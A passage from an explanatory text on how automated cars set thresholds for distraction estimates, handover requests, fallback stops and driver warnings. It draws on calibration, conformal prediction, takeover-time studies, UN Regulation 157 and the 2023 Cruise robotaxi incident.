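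The result also depends on the tables' assumption that a rock ahead makes a distracted driver aware with probability 0.95. If a rock appears after the first reading, a second reading of three blinks gives a 17% chance of distraction instead of 91%. Drivers looking at a phone may not notice the rock, and the assumption lowers the estimated chance of distraction when an accurate estimate matters most.

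Each reading of three blinks multiplies the odds of distraction by seven, which is correct only if the readings are independent evidence. A driver with dry eyes blinks often even when she is paying attention, so the second reading repeats the error of the first and the 91% probability of distraction is too high. This error cannot be detected from ordinary driving data, because nobody records whether the driver was actually distracted. Ríos Insua and colleagues note that the driver's state can be observed only in experiments, and they assume that the controller knows the tables.

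### Calibration, and why a score of 0.9 need not mean 90%

To check calibration, engineers sort past forecasts into groups and compare the average forecast in each group with how often the event happened. Here are 1,000 invented forecasts:

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Events | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| 40% | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

A reliability diagram plots the last column against the first. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two columns, weighted by the number of forecasts. Here it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 6 percentage points.

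A small average gap does not guarantee a good forecast. Software that always predicted 21%, the overall share of events, would have an average gap of zero but would be useless for deciding when to warn. The size of a gap also matters less than whether it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the threshold. With a threshold of 25%, the error in the bottom row does not change the decision, because the car should act at both 60% and 90%. Observed shares are also unreliable in groups with few cases. With 60 events in 100 cases, the true share is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

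Neural networks often produce scores between 0 and 1, but only because their last layer squeezes the output into that range. During training, a network can usually reduce its loss by pushing the scores of examples it already gets right closer to 0 or 1. On new images, it makes more mistakes than such extreme scores imply.

Suppose an overconfident network states odds that are the square of the true odds. When it states a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the true odds are 1 to 3, or 25%. If the engineers set the threshold at 10%, the effective threshold is therefore a true probability of 25%, and the implied cost ratio *M*/*F* also differs from the one they chose.

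| Chosen threshold | True probability at that score | Intended *M*/*F* | *M*/*F* in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5% | 49 | 7 |
| 10% | 25% | 9 | 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 75% | 1/9 | 1/3 |

This car warns of roadworks later than intended and classifies the driver as distracted sooner than intended. Its engineers would have to set the threshold at 1.2% for it to act at a true probability of 10%.

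It is usually better to correct the scores by using held-out data to fit a curve that converts each score into an observed frequency. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, propose this for a camera-based object detector. Their model estimates the probability that each detected object is real and keeps the object if that probability is at least 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. This rule is the cost formula with λ = *M*/*F*. They have fitted the model on 21,831 labelled images but have not finished evaluating it.

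Recalibration corrects only the probabilities of objects the detector has found, so it cannot help with objects the detector misses. According to the same paper, Kuzucu and colleagues reduced a calibration error in artificial fog from 18.5 to 10.0, but the fog still made their detector worse at locating objects.

### Acting on a bound

Engineers who do not trust a single estimate can calculate a range and act on one end of it. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) do this for perception faults in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*. Many of these faults are harmless, such as overlooking a parked car far from the planned path, and a vehicle that stopped for every fault would make little progress.

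Their method compares the scene as the car perceives it with a plausible alternative that corrects the suspected fault, for example by adding an obstacle that the radar detected and the camera missed. A prediction model samples 1,000 possible futures for each scene and gives every future a danger score. Let *A* be the score in the perceived scene, *B* the score in the alternative, and θ the level below which a share *p* of the perceived futures stay. The relative scenario risk is

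Pr(*B* > θ | *A* ≤ θ),

the probability that the alternative scene is dangerous by this standard when the perceived one is not.

With *n* samples, the observed shares may be off by up to ε = √(ln(2/α) / 2*n*) at a confidence level of 1 − α. For 1,000 samples and 90% confidence, ε is 0.039. The method also accounts for the unknown relationship between *A* and *B*, and gives a lower and an upper bound on the risk. The alarm goes off when the lower bound exceeds 0.9, which at *p* = 0.9 requires about 95% of the alternative futures to be dangerous.

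Waiting for the lower bound to reach the threshold protects against false alarms but not misses. Acting on the upper bound would protect against misses instead, and with the same settings the car would raise the alarm when roughly 77% of the alternative futures were dangerous.

The researchers tested the method on 100 simulated scenarios with built-in faults, 24 of which ended in a collision. At *p* = 0.99, it detected 22 of the collisions (92%) and raised 5 false alarms. At *p* = 0.90, it detected 23, but its precision of 55% implies 19 false alarms. The better of two existing methods, which compares collision probabilities, also detected 92% of the collisions in its best setting, but only 28% of its alarms were correct. At *p* = 0.99, the new method's first alarm came an average of 4.7 seconds before the collision (median 3.0 seconds).

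The guarantee is hard to reconcile with that best result. At *p* = 0.99, the formula requires the score below which 102.9% of the perceived futures fall (0.99 + 0.039). This is impossible, so the lower bound is zero and the alarm should never go off. Presumably the program uses the highest sampled score instead, which the theorem does not cover. The formula would need about 15,000 samples to work at this setting.

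The bound also covers only sampling error. It assumes that the prediction model is right, that the car has noticed the fault, and that the alternative scenes include the real one. In the tests, the researchers built the alternatives by adding slight noise to the true scene, so the car did not have to infer them from its sensors. If every sensor misses a stalled trailer, the software has no alternative scene to compare and cannot compute a bound.

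### Choosing the cut-off from held-out cases

Conformal prediction does not require the forecast to be a correct probability. Engineers treat the forecast as a score and use held-out cases with known outcomes to choose a cut-off that keeps misses below a chosen rate. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to driver warnings. The software predicts where nearby vehicles will go and uses the predicted distance to them as the score, weighted so that vehicles in the car's direction of travel count as closer. A low score means danger. The engineers then collect recorded cases that became unsafe, meaning that the real distance fell below a limit.

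With 39 unsafe cases and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the cut-off is the second-highest score, and the car warns whenever a new score is no higher than that. Another unsafe case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the ranking. The car misses it only if it takes one of the top two, which has a probability of 2/40, or 5%. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the cut-off is the *j*th lowest of *n* scores, where *j* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is now the permitted miss rate.

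The method assumes that the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to have occurred in any order. It does not require good predictions. When Luo and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers in a robot-grasping test, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but the false-alarm rate was between 90% and 95%.

The driver warnings were tested on two sets of recorded drives, nuScenes and Lyft, with about 50 to 70 unsafe cases used to set the cut-off. Over 100 random divisions of the data, the average miss rate stayed within the theoretical limit, and on nuScenes the false-alarm rate was well below 1%. The data were shuffled before being divided, so the test cases resembled the calibration cases by design. The method assumes this resemblance, so the experiment confirms that it works when the assumption holds but cannot show how often that happens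 on the road.

The 5% miss rate is also guaranteed only on average over the sets of unsafe cases that the engineers might have collected. In the example with 39 independent cases, there is about a 9% chance that the resulting cut-off misses more than 10% of unsafe situations. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports the same weakness in 1,000 trials on nuScenes. The ordinary method met its target on average but, unlike other methods in the paper, did not meet the stricter requirement that most individual calibration sets reach that target.

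Fixing the miss rate does not limit the number of false alarms, so the engineers may end up with a ratio of *M* to *F* that they would not have chosen.

### Rare events and changed conditions

Luo and colleagues' method needs more than 1/α − 1 unsafe cases for a miss rate of α, so a miss rate of 5% takes at least 20. With fewer, the method warns every time. They contrast this with a standard statistical guarantee, which by their formula needs about 600 cases for 95% confidence. For a fixed threshold, 59 cases are enough if it misses none of them. A miss rate of one in a thousand takes at least 1,000 unsafe cases with Luo and colleagues' method, and separate thresholds for ten kinds of weather take 1,000 for each kind. Nobody can collect that many fatal crashes, so engineers have to count close approaches as unsafe. The guarantee then applies to close approaches, and a system could satisfy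 it while missing most of the few that would have been fatal.

Changed conditions break exchangeability, and recent tests on driving data suggest that this can raise miss rates considerably. Taylor and colleagues set a cut-off on clear days so that a detector would miss at most 20% of the objects in an image, but at night it missed 28–36%. Separate cut-offs for each condition brought the misses back within the limit, though with 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A car also cannot always select the right cut-off, since the team's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably tell fog from other conditions. The team used a general-purpose detector without retraining it for driving, so a production system might do better at night.

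The changes that matter are hard to identify in advance. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* tested a simple predictor that assumes constant velocity. In Boston, 90% of its position forecasts had errors within 23.9 metres, compared with 23.7 metres in Singapore. The same measure rose from 20.2 metres for straight driving to 29.7 metres for turning, because the constant-velocity assumption suits a straight road in either city but fails in a bend. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) lists weather, lighting and different sensors as further changes that can invalidate the guarantee.

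There are several remedies, and each relies on an assumption. Engineers can give more weight to held-out cases that resemble current conditions, if they know how the conditions differ. *When Environments Shift* (2026) proposes measuring an observable quantity such as traffic density, generating synthetic data to match it, and widening the safety margin to allow for errors in that data. Luo and colleagues suggest collecting a new set of about 50 unsafe cases, which is practical but only helps once somebody has noticed the change.

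The system can also change the conditions it forecasts. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes how other road users react differently once a car drives according to its conformal forecasts, so the data behind those forecasts no longer apply. The paper proposes alternating between collecting new data and adjusting the forecasts until both stabilize. Driver warnings pose a related problem, because when a driver brakes after a warning, nobody learns whether the situation would otherwise have become unsafe. The unsafe cases that a fleet records will therefore include a disproportionate share that the system missed, and engineers who recalibrate on them without a correction will set the cut-off too high and cause more false alarms.

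## How much time to give the driver, and what the car does if nobody responds

A handover request helps only if the driver takes control before the car reaches the limit of what it can handle. Drivers differ so much in how long they take that no practical time budget is long enough for all of them. Engineers therefore have to choose what share of drivers may exceed it, and the car needs a safe fallback for when one does.

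### From the request to safe control

The driver in the roadworks example may notice the chime, put her book down and reach the wheel within a second or two, but she does not yet know which lane is closed or whether a lorry is overtaking her. She still has to look at the road and the mirrors, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and then act. The steps overlap, and people may grab the wheel while still looking around.

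By ISO's definition, takeover time ends when manual driving starts, but researchers disagree on when that is. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They found that some researchers measure to the first physical sign of readiness, such as a hand on the wheel or the press of a button. Others measure to the first deliberate input, usually a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed by more than 10%. The reviewers prefer deliberate input, partly because two earlier studies found that the time to physical readiness hardly changes across situations. A car that checked only for hands on the wheel would therefore detect little difference between an easy takeover and a hard one.

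A simulator study with 57 drivers also suggests that a driver can press the takeover button promptly and still drive badly afterwards. In *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a dissertation by the review's first author, Liang (2026) tried to predict how drivers would respond from personal characteristics such as age and driving style. Adding measures of how well drivers knew the traffic around them reduced the prediction error by 9% for pressing the button, but by only 6% for takeover time. Measures of spare capacity, meaning how far a driver's ability exceeds the demands of the moment, reduced the error by 12% for takeover time and 13% for the hardest braking, but by only 3% for pressing the button.

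The experiments below generally count the time budget up to the moment the car would reach the obstacle, so the budget includes the time needed to swerve or brake. A driver given seven seconds in such an experiment therefore has less than seven seconds to take over.

### What the experiments measured

The customary budget of seven seconds comes from a 2013 simulator study by Gold and colleagues. At 120 km/h, drivers given five seconds took over after 2.1 seconds on average, and those given seven took over after 2.9. Gold and colleagues suggested giving drivers at least seven seconds but, according to the 2026 review, also noted that drivers with seven seconds still had a poor grasp of the situation.

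Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a long tail of slow values. Each figure is an average over a group of drivers, so individual drivers must vary even more. They also found that drivers who have more time take longer to respond and tend to perform better. Takeover times measured when drivers have seven seconds are therefore weak evidence of how quickly they respond when they have fifteen.

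Eriksson and Stanton (2017) also found a long tail of slow responses, and concluded that seven seconds may not be enough for most drivers in real takeovers. Traffic and age account for some of the variation. Körber and colleagues (2016) found that young drivers with no other task needed an average of 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 in dense traffic, and that older drivers were about as fast. Li and colleagues (2018) tested drivers who were reading, and measured 3.6 seconds for younger people and 4.3 for older people.

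Takeover times on real roads are shorter. Favarò and colleagues (2019) examined 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded while testing automated cars in California. The average was about 1.1 seconds, and the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The people in those cars were presumably test drivers watching the road, so these times reflect how fast an alert person can react. They are of little help in deciding how long to give a driver who is reading.

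The time budgets researchers recommend also depend on which ones they tested. The 2026 review lists eleven experiments with recommendations from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer. Wu and colleagues (2024), for example, tested 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds and recommended 15. Seven seconds may be favored partly because many experiments tested nothing longer.

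### Why the slow tail matters more than the mean

Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow times, with a median of 3 seconds. The "spread" in this table is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time. The figures are hypothetical.

| Spread | Mean | Slower than 7 s | Slower than 10 s | Time within which 99.9% take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4 s | 4.5% | 0.8% | 14 s |
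| 0.7 | 3.8 s | 11.3% | 4.3% | 26 s |

The two groups have the same median, and their means differ by less than half a second, but more than five times as many drivers in the second group need over ten seconds. The lower spread is realistic for drivers who are reading. If the times Li and colleagues measured for younger readers are log-normal, their mean and standard deviation imply a median of 3.2 seconds and a spread of 0.47.

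If the seven seconds end when the car would hit an obstacle, and steering around it takes two seconds, the driver has five seconds to take over. With a spread of 0.5, 15% of drivers would take longer than that.

A small experiment can easily miss the rare, very slow responses. With 30 drivers and a spread of 0.5, there is a 79% chance that nobody takes longer than ten seconds. With a spread of 0.7, the chance is still 27%. If nobody does take longer, the experimenters might conclude that ten seconds is enough for everyone.

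Averages can also mislead engineers about which design is better. In the simulator study in *Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation*, Dinparastdjadid (2020) used time budgets of 3, 6 and 9 seconds and varied how much drivers had to look away from the road. These conditions affected the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of takeover time differently. A new display could therefore speed up typical drivers and lower the mean without helping slow drivers. Dinparastdjadid urges designers to consider the tails, although even the 85th percentile leaves out the slowest 15% of drivers.

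### What an early request costs

Requesting a handover earlier gives slow drivers more time, but it relies on a longer forecast. The car in the previous section needs 100 metres of visibility. The same model that gave a 12% chance of visibility being below that limit five seconds ahead gives a 28% chance at 20 seconds. If the handover threshold is 25%, the car requests a handover when it uses the 20-second forecast but not when it uses the five-second one. In 72% of such cases, visibility will still be good enough 20 seconds after the request.

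The problem rarely arises for events the car can foresee from its map, so it makes sense to ask the driver early to take over for a motorway exit, and to wait longer before asking for fog.

Too much time may also make the takeover worse. A driver who sees nothing wrong ahead may take the request for a false alarm and go back to what she was doing. The 2026 review draws an upside-down U, in which results improve as the budget grows beyond the takeover time and then slowly get worse. The curve is a sketch, not a fit to data, and there is little evidence for the decline. Huang and Pitts (2022), whom the reviewers cite for the false-alarm effect, tested only 4 and 7 seconds. Wan and Wu (2018) tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 acceptable, since longer budgets brought no significant gain in safety. In Yin and Pan (2020), older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

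The needless handovers are a firmer reason against very early requests than any harm from the extra seconds.

### Fixed and adaptive budgets

A fixed time budget has to be long enough for drivers who are slow to take over, so faster drivers get takeover requests earlier than necessary. An adaptive budget varies with who is driving and what they are doing.

In an invented example, half of all requests reach attentive drivers, whose median takeover time is 2 seconds, and half reach absorbed drivers, whose median is 5 seconds. The spread is 0.4 in both groups, and the engineers want no more than 1% of drivers to be too slow.

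- A fixed budget has to be 11.4 seconds. Nearly all the drivers who are too slow are then absorbed ones.
- An adaptive budget is 5.1 seconds for attentive drivers and 12.7 for absorbed ones, or 8.9 on average.

The adaptive car can wait six seconds longer before it disturbs an attentive driver, and many false alarms will resolve themselves in that time. But if the camera mistakes one absorbed driver in ten for an attentive one, almost half of those misjudged drivers will need more than 5.1 seconds, and the overall share of drivers who are too slow rises from 1% to 3.4%. The fixed budget doesn't have this weakness. One mistake in ten is not a pessimistic assumption, given how uncertain the estimates of distraction in the previous section were.

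Liang proposes setting the time budget at the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the study, 57 drivers aged 18 to 72 took over in a simulator at Delft University of Technology, in nine situations that combined three levels of traffic with three memory tasks. They always had seven seconds to avoid a collision, and all of them did. Denser traffic made them brake harder, steer more sharply and perceive more risk. After each takeover, they said how much more or less time they would have liked.

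They usually wanted more. The median preference closely followed the line

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds,

which gives 7.9 seconds for a takeover time of 2 seconds and 10.4 for one of 5. Liang simplified this into a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to predicted takeover times of up to 3 seconds and 5.30 seconds to longer ones. The rule has an odd jump. A driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while a slightly slower driver, at 3.1, gets only 8.4.

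Drivers also performed best, and felt safest, when they had five or six seconds left after taking over, and Liang treats this as a possible optimum. But everyone had the same seven seconds, so the drivers with five or six seconds left were those who took over within one or two. They may have done well because they were skilled or had an easy situation. The experiment also doesn't show how much a slow driver would gain from having more than seven seconds. In an earlier experiment, Li and colleagues (2021) varied the time left after the takeover from three to six seconds and settled on four.

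The adaptive rule predicted the drivers' stated preferences with a 13% lower average error than a fixed budget of seven seconds. Liang calculated this afterwards, and no one has driven with the adaptive budgets. Because most drivers wanted more than seven seconds, a fixed budget of nine or ten seconds might have achieved much of this improvement, but the dissertation does not make that comparison.

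Takeover time is also hard to predict. Using only personal characteristics, the dissertation's model was off by one second on average. Such a model predicts a typical time, so about half of drivers will be slower than predicted. The buffer has to cover this error as well as the manoeuvre. Predicting a high percentile of each driver's takeover time would be safer, as the analysis of tails suggests, but it requires far more data per driver than a simulator session supplies.

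### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Many countries let manufacturers decide only partly how much time to give the driver. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input, on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic and are closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register. The original version covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and the amended text, in force since January 2023, covers speeds up to 130 km/h.

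The regulation demands "sufficient time" for a safe handover but does not translate this into a number of seconds. When the request has to come depends on the reason for it:

- For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must come early enough that the car could still stop before the event if nobody responded.
- For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or bad weather, it must come as soon as the system detects the event.
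- For a failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation, it must come immediately.

After that, the car follows a fixed sequence.

| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows the request, adds a sound or vibration, turns off entertainment on its built-in screens and drives on, if necessary more slowly |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the request and adds a vibration or jolt if it did not start with one |
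| 10 s at the earliest | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre and turns on the hazard lights |
| Until it stops | Brakes, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, and keeps trying to alert the driver |

The ten seconds are a minimum, so a manufacturer may wait longer. Mercedes-Benz gave drivers ten seconds, according to Liang. With that limit, between 0.8% and 4.3% of requests in the log-normal illustration would end with the car starting to stop. The driver can still take over while the car slows down.

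These figures give a minimum notice for planned events. At 130 km/h, a car that drives on for ten seconds covers 361 metres, then needs another 163 metres and nine more seconds to stop, braking at 4 metres per second squared. The request therefore has to come about 19 seconds and 524 metres before the exit, unless the car slows down while it waits. At 60 km/h, 14 seconds and about 200 metres are enough.

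When an event is unplanned, the time available depends on how far ahead the sensors detect it. A car travelling at 130 km/h that detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead would reach the blockage in 5.5 seconds, before the ten seconds are over. The regulation requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary obstacle at any speed at which it operates, so the car brakes while the request is still running. Normal braking takes 163 of the 200 metres, so the car has about one second before it must start to brake.

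In sudden danger, the regulation relies on the car and does not need the driver to respond. If avoiding a collision would take braking at 5 metres per second squared or more, the regulation requires an emergency manoeuvre. The car brakes as hard as necessary or swerves, and the driver's attempt to switch the system off may have no effect until the danger has passed. Afterwards, the system continues driving.

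As an exception, the car may start its minimal risk manoeuvre immediately after a serious failure, such as a failed control unit or a loss of power to the brakes. It might no longer be able to meet the other requirements, but it must still aim to make a safe handover possible. The driver could therefore have the least time to take over when the automation is least able to help.

The regulation also requires more than hands on the wheel. During a request to take over, the system may switch itself off when the driver is holding the wheel and is attentive. It infers attention from a gaze towards the road or the mirrors, or from the position of the head. Any one of these signs is enough, although none shows that the driver has understood what she sees.

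### Stopping is also a risk

If the car can stop by itself, a driver's failure to respond within the time budget does not have to lead to a crash. The risk then comes from the stop. A stationary car on a motorway can be hit from behind, and its occupants may get out and walk among the traffic.

The regulation requires the car to stop where the circumstances allow this "greatest minimisation of risk". Depending on the car and the road, that may be the hard shoulder, an emergency bay, the slowest lane or the lane it is already in. A system that cannot change lanes during this manoeuvre may not drive faster than 60 km/h, presumably because stopping in a live lane is more dangerous when the surrounding traffic is fast.

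Pulling over is also risky, because the car has to cross lanes that others are using. The regulation lets the car disturb other traffic slightly more when pulling over than during an ordinary lane change. In an ordinary lane change, the car must not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3.0 metres per second squared, and must leave it a gap of at least one second. When pulling over, the car must aim to keep that braking to no more than 3.7 metres per second squared, and the gap may shrink to half a second if the car is moving towards the hard shoulder or a slower lane. The car normally has to wait three seconds after starting the manoeuvre before it changes lanes.

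Whether the car should stop in its lane or pull over depends on which of its systems still work. Suppose that stopping in lane leads to a collision once in 500 times and pulling over once in 2,000, so the car should pull over. If a rear sensor has failed and pulling over now leads to a collision once in 100 times, the car should stop in its lane. A car that always does the same thing would take the greater risk in one of these cases. These rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain because such stops are rare and few level 3 cars are on the road.

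Waiting longer reduces the number of stops. With a spread of 0.7, 43 of 1,000 requests go unanswered for ten seconds and 11 for fifteen. But to wait five seconds longer at 130 km/h, the car has to make its request 180 metres earlier, when its forecast of the road ahead is less certain. If that raises the number of requests from 1,000 to 1,500, the number of stops still falls to 16, but 500 more drivers have to take over unnecessarily. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a needless handover does compared with a stop on the motorway, and neither harm is well known.

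A driver who wakes up to find the car braking may grab the wheel without meaning to take over. Under the regulation, a steering movement therefore overrides the system only if its force and duration exceed a "reasonable threshold", which must vary with whether the driver appears to be attentive. The system is also allowed to weaken or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision. Manufacturers choose the values and have to justify them to the testing authority. A threshold that is too low lets a startled driver cancel a safe stop halfway across a lane, while one that is too high prevents a driver from steering away from a danger that the car has missed.

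### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

A robotaxi with no driver to take over, operated by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, made the wrong fallback manoeuvre on 2 October 2023. According to Fortune (2024), another car struck a woman and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. The software classified the event as a side impact, and the robotaxi started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), severely injuring her, but she survived.

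Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the technical causes. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent identified. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of its body had hit her, and had its own position wrong. These errors led it to drive on instead of making an emergency stop.

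Cruise was paying the firms that produced both reports. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors. Koopman (2024), who used the two reports to analyse the crash, notes that the published technical part is redacted. However, the technical findings are unflattering to Cruise, which makes them easier to believe than an account that cleared the company.

Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor side impact, because it clears the lane. The decision depended on how sure the car had to be that nobody was underneath, which the cost formula can also determine. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a city street for a while, the car should stay where it is whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds 0.01%. If one in 200 of the collisions it classifies as side impacts involved a trapped person, the chance would be 0.5%,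 fifty times the threshold, but software that acts only on the most probable type of collision would still pull over.

Unlike pulling over immediately, staying put can also be corrected, because the car can still pull over a few minutes later, after someone has looked underneath.

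## When to warn the driver

A warning leaves the driving mode unchanged. The car may warn the driver of a hazard ahead, an approaching limit of its design domain, or the driver's inattention. A needless chime does little harm, so the cost formula gives a low threshold for warnings. But a low threshold produces many false alarms, and drivers who hear many of them respond differently to correct warnings.

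### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

Suppose danger is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks of the road. A detector raises the alarm in 99% of the dangerous checks and in 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 checks, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are harmless, so the detector gives 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, which means only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

In *Alarm effectiveness in driver-centred collision-warning systems* (1997), Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba pointed out that engineers tend to judge a detector by its hits and false alarms, while a driver who hears an alarm needs to know how likely it is to be true. That probability depends heavily on how common danger is. The table gives the share of alarms that are correct for a detector with a 99% hit rate.

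| Danger present in | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 0.1% | False-alarm rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 check in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 check in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 check in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Improving the hit rate hardly helps. Even with 100% hits, the share of alarms that signal real danger in the 1-in-1,000 case is still 9%. Only reducing false alarms makes much difference. If danger becomes ten times rarer, the false-alarm rate has to fall to a tenth of what it was to keep the alarms equally believable.

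A threshold can be right even if most of the alarms it produces are false. If one danger occurs in 1,000 checks, and missing it is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, then having no detector results in 50 units of harm, where one unit is the harm of a false alarm. With the detector, the same checks result in about 10 units from false alarms and almost none from misses. This assumes that drivers act on every correct alarm. If they act on fewer than one in five, the alarms do more harm by annoying drivers than they prevent, and it would be better not to give them.

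### Alarms that drivers stop believing

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. If drivers did the same with the detector above, they would respond to 9% of its alarms, well below the break-even point of 20%.

This is a poor strategy when responding is easy. Like the engineer, a driver who hears an alarm has to weigh the consequences of responding to a false alarm against those of ignoring a real one. Glancing up from the radio takes little effort, so she should do it even for an alarm that is right one time in ten. Braking hard on a motorway is riskier, so it calls for a more reliable alarm.

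Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, used a calculation of this type to judge drivers' decisions. They asked 315 people how much they would gain or lose by responding in various ways to an automated car's suggestions, then watched two groups of 54 respond in a simulator. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, their choices came close to the best ones by their own valuations. With less time, they tended to take the cautious option whatever the car suggested. So drivers may respond to a late alarm even when its credibility is low, but they may choose the wrong response.

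Drivers also tolerate some false alarms better than others. Lees and Lee (2007) separated alarms with no visible cause from unnecessary alarms, where drivers could see what had triggered the system but did not need the help. Alarms with no visible cause reduced trust and compliance, while unnecessary alarms, if anything, increased them. Drivers of two cars with the same number of false alarms can therefore differ in how well they respond. Lowering the threshold probably harms trust and compliance less if it mainly adds alarms about braking lorries that turn out to be harmless than if it adds alarms about shadows.

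Wickens and Dixon (2007) compared results from 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids, most of them outside driving. Below a reliability of about 70%, people generally did worse with the aid than without it. Reliability in these studies meant the share of all judgments that were correct, which is 99% for the detector in the example, so the 70% threshold doesn't apply directly to the example's 9%.

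Collision warnings seem to reduce crashes on real roads. Cicchino (2017) compared police-reported crash rates for American cars with and without them, and found that cars with warnings ran into the car in front 27% less often. For cars that could also brake automatically, the reduction was about 50%. A warning can evidently be useful even if most of its alarms are unnecessary, provided the driver leaves it on.

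Many drivers have their lane warnings switched off. Reagan and colleagues (2018), at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, checked the settings of 983 cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Front crash prevention was on in 93% of the cars that had it, but lane-departure warning or lane-keeping was on in only 51%. The study did not record why, but a likely reason is that lane warnings also go off when drivers cross a line on purpose without signalling, which happens far more often than a near-collision. When the warning is off, the miss rate is 100% regardless of the threshold.

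### Watching more when alarms are known to miss

Meyer (2004) distinguished compliance, which is responding when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is feeling safe when it is silent. False alarms should weaken compliance, and misses should weaken reliance. A driver who knows that the car misses motorcycles will keep looking for them, even if she trusts every alarm.

The separation between reliance and compliance is not perfect. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had students steer a cursor while watching gauges for faults, with an aid whose errors were mostly false alarms or mostly misses. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance, while false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance and harmed overall performance more. This is a reason to set the threshold somewhat higher than one driver's annoyance would suggest, although the students had less to lose from ignoring an alarm than a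 driver does.

Conversely, people watch less when a system almost never fails. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants caught 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability visibly varied, compared with 33% when its reliability was constant.

Suppose, for illustration, that drivers behaved the same way. If a system misses 10% of hazards and a wary driver catches 82% of the ones it misses, 1.8% of hazards go unnoticed. If an improved system misses only 4% but a relaxed driver catches 33% of those, about 2.7% go unnoticed. Engineers cannot assume that the driver's vigilance stays the same when they change a threshold, which is one reason supervised cars also monitor the driver.

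### Early and late warnings

With a single threshold, engineers have to choose between an early warning that is often false and a credible one that comes late. Lee, McGehee and colleagues (2002) distracted drivers in a simulator just before the car in front braked. An early warning reduced collisions by 81% and a late one by 50%, compared with no warning.

Two warning levels make it easier to choose a threshold. In the 1,000 approaches to roadworks used earlier, a single alarm at a forecast of 5% goes off 500 times and is right 26% of the time. If the car instead gives a quiet signal between 5% and 25% and an urgent alarm above that, the urgent alarm goes off 200 times and is right half the time. The quiet signal is right only 10% of the time, but a small icon or a soft tone takes little of the driver's attention. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) proposed this approach and called it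 a likelihood alarm display. Lee, Hoffman and Hayes (2004) found that drivers given graded collision warnings kept a larger safety margin and reacted inappropriately to fewer nuisance alarms than drivers given single-stage warnings.

The early signal is useful only if it comes well before the late one. If the forecast rises by 2 percentage points a second, thresholds of 20% and 25% give the driver 2.5 seconds between the two signals, and thresholds of 10% and 25% give 7.5 seconds. At that rate, the gap would have to be at least 7 points to leave the 3.5 seconds that drivers in Zhang and colleagues' study needed for a considered decision. When a hazard appears suddenly, the forecast crosses both thresholds at once, however far apart they are. Drivers may also learn to ignore the early signal and wait for the urgent one.

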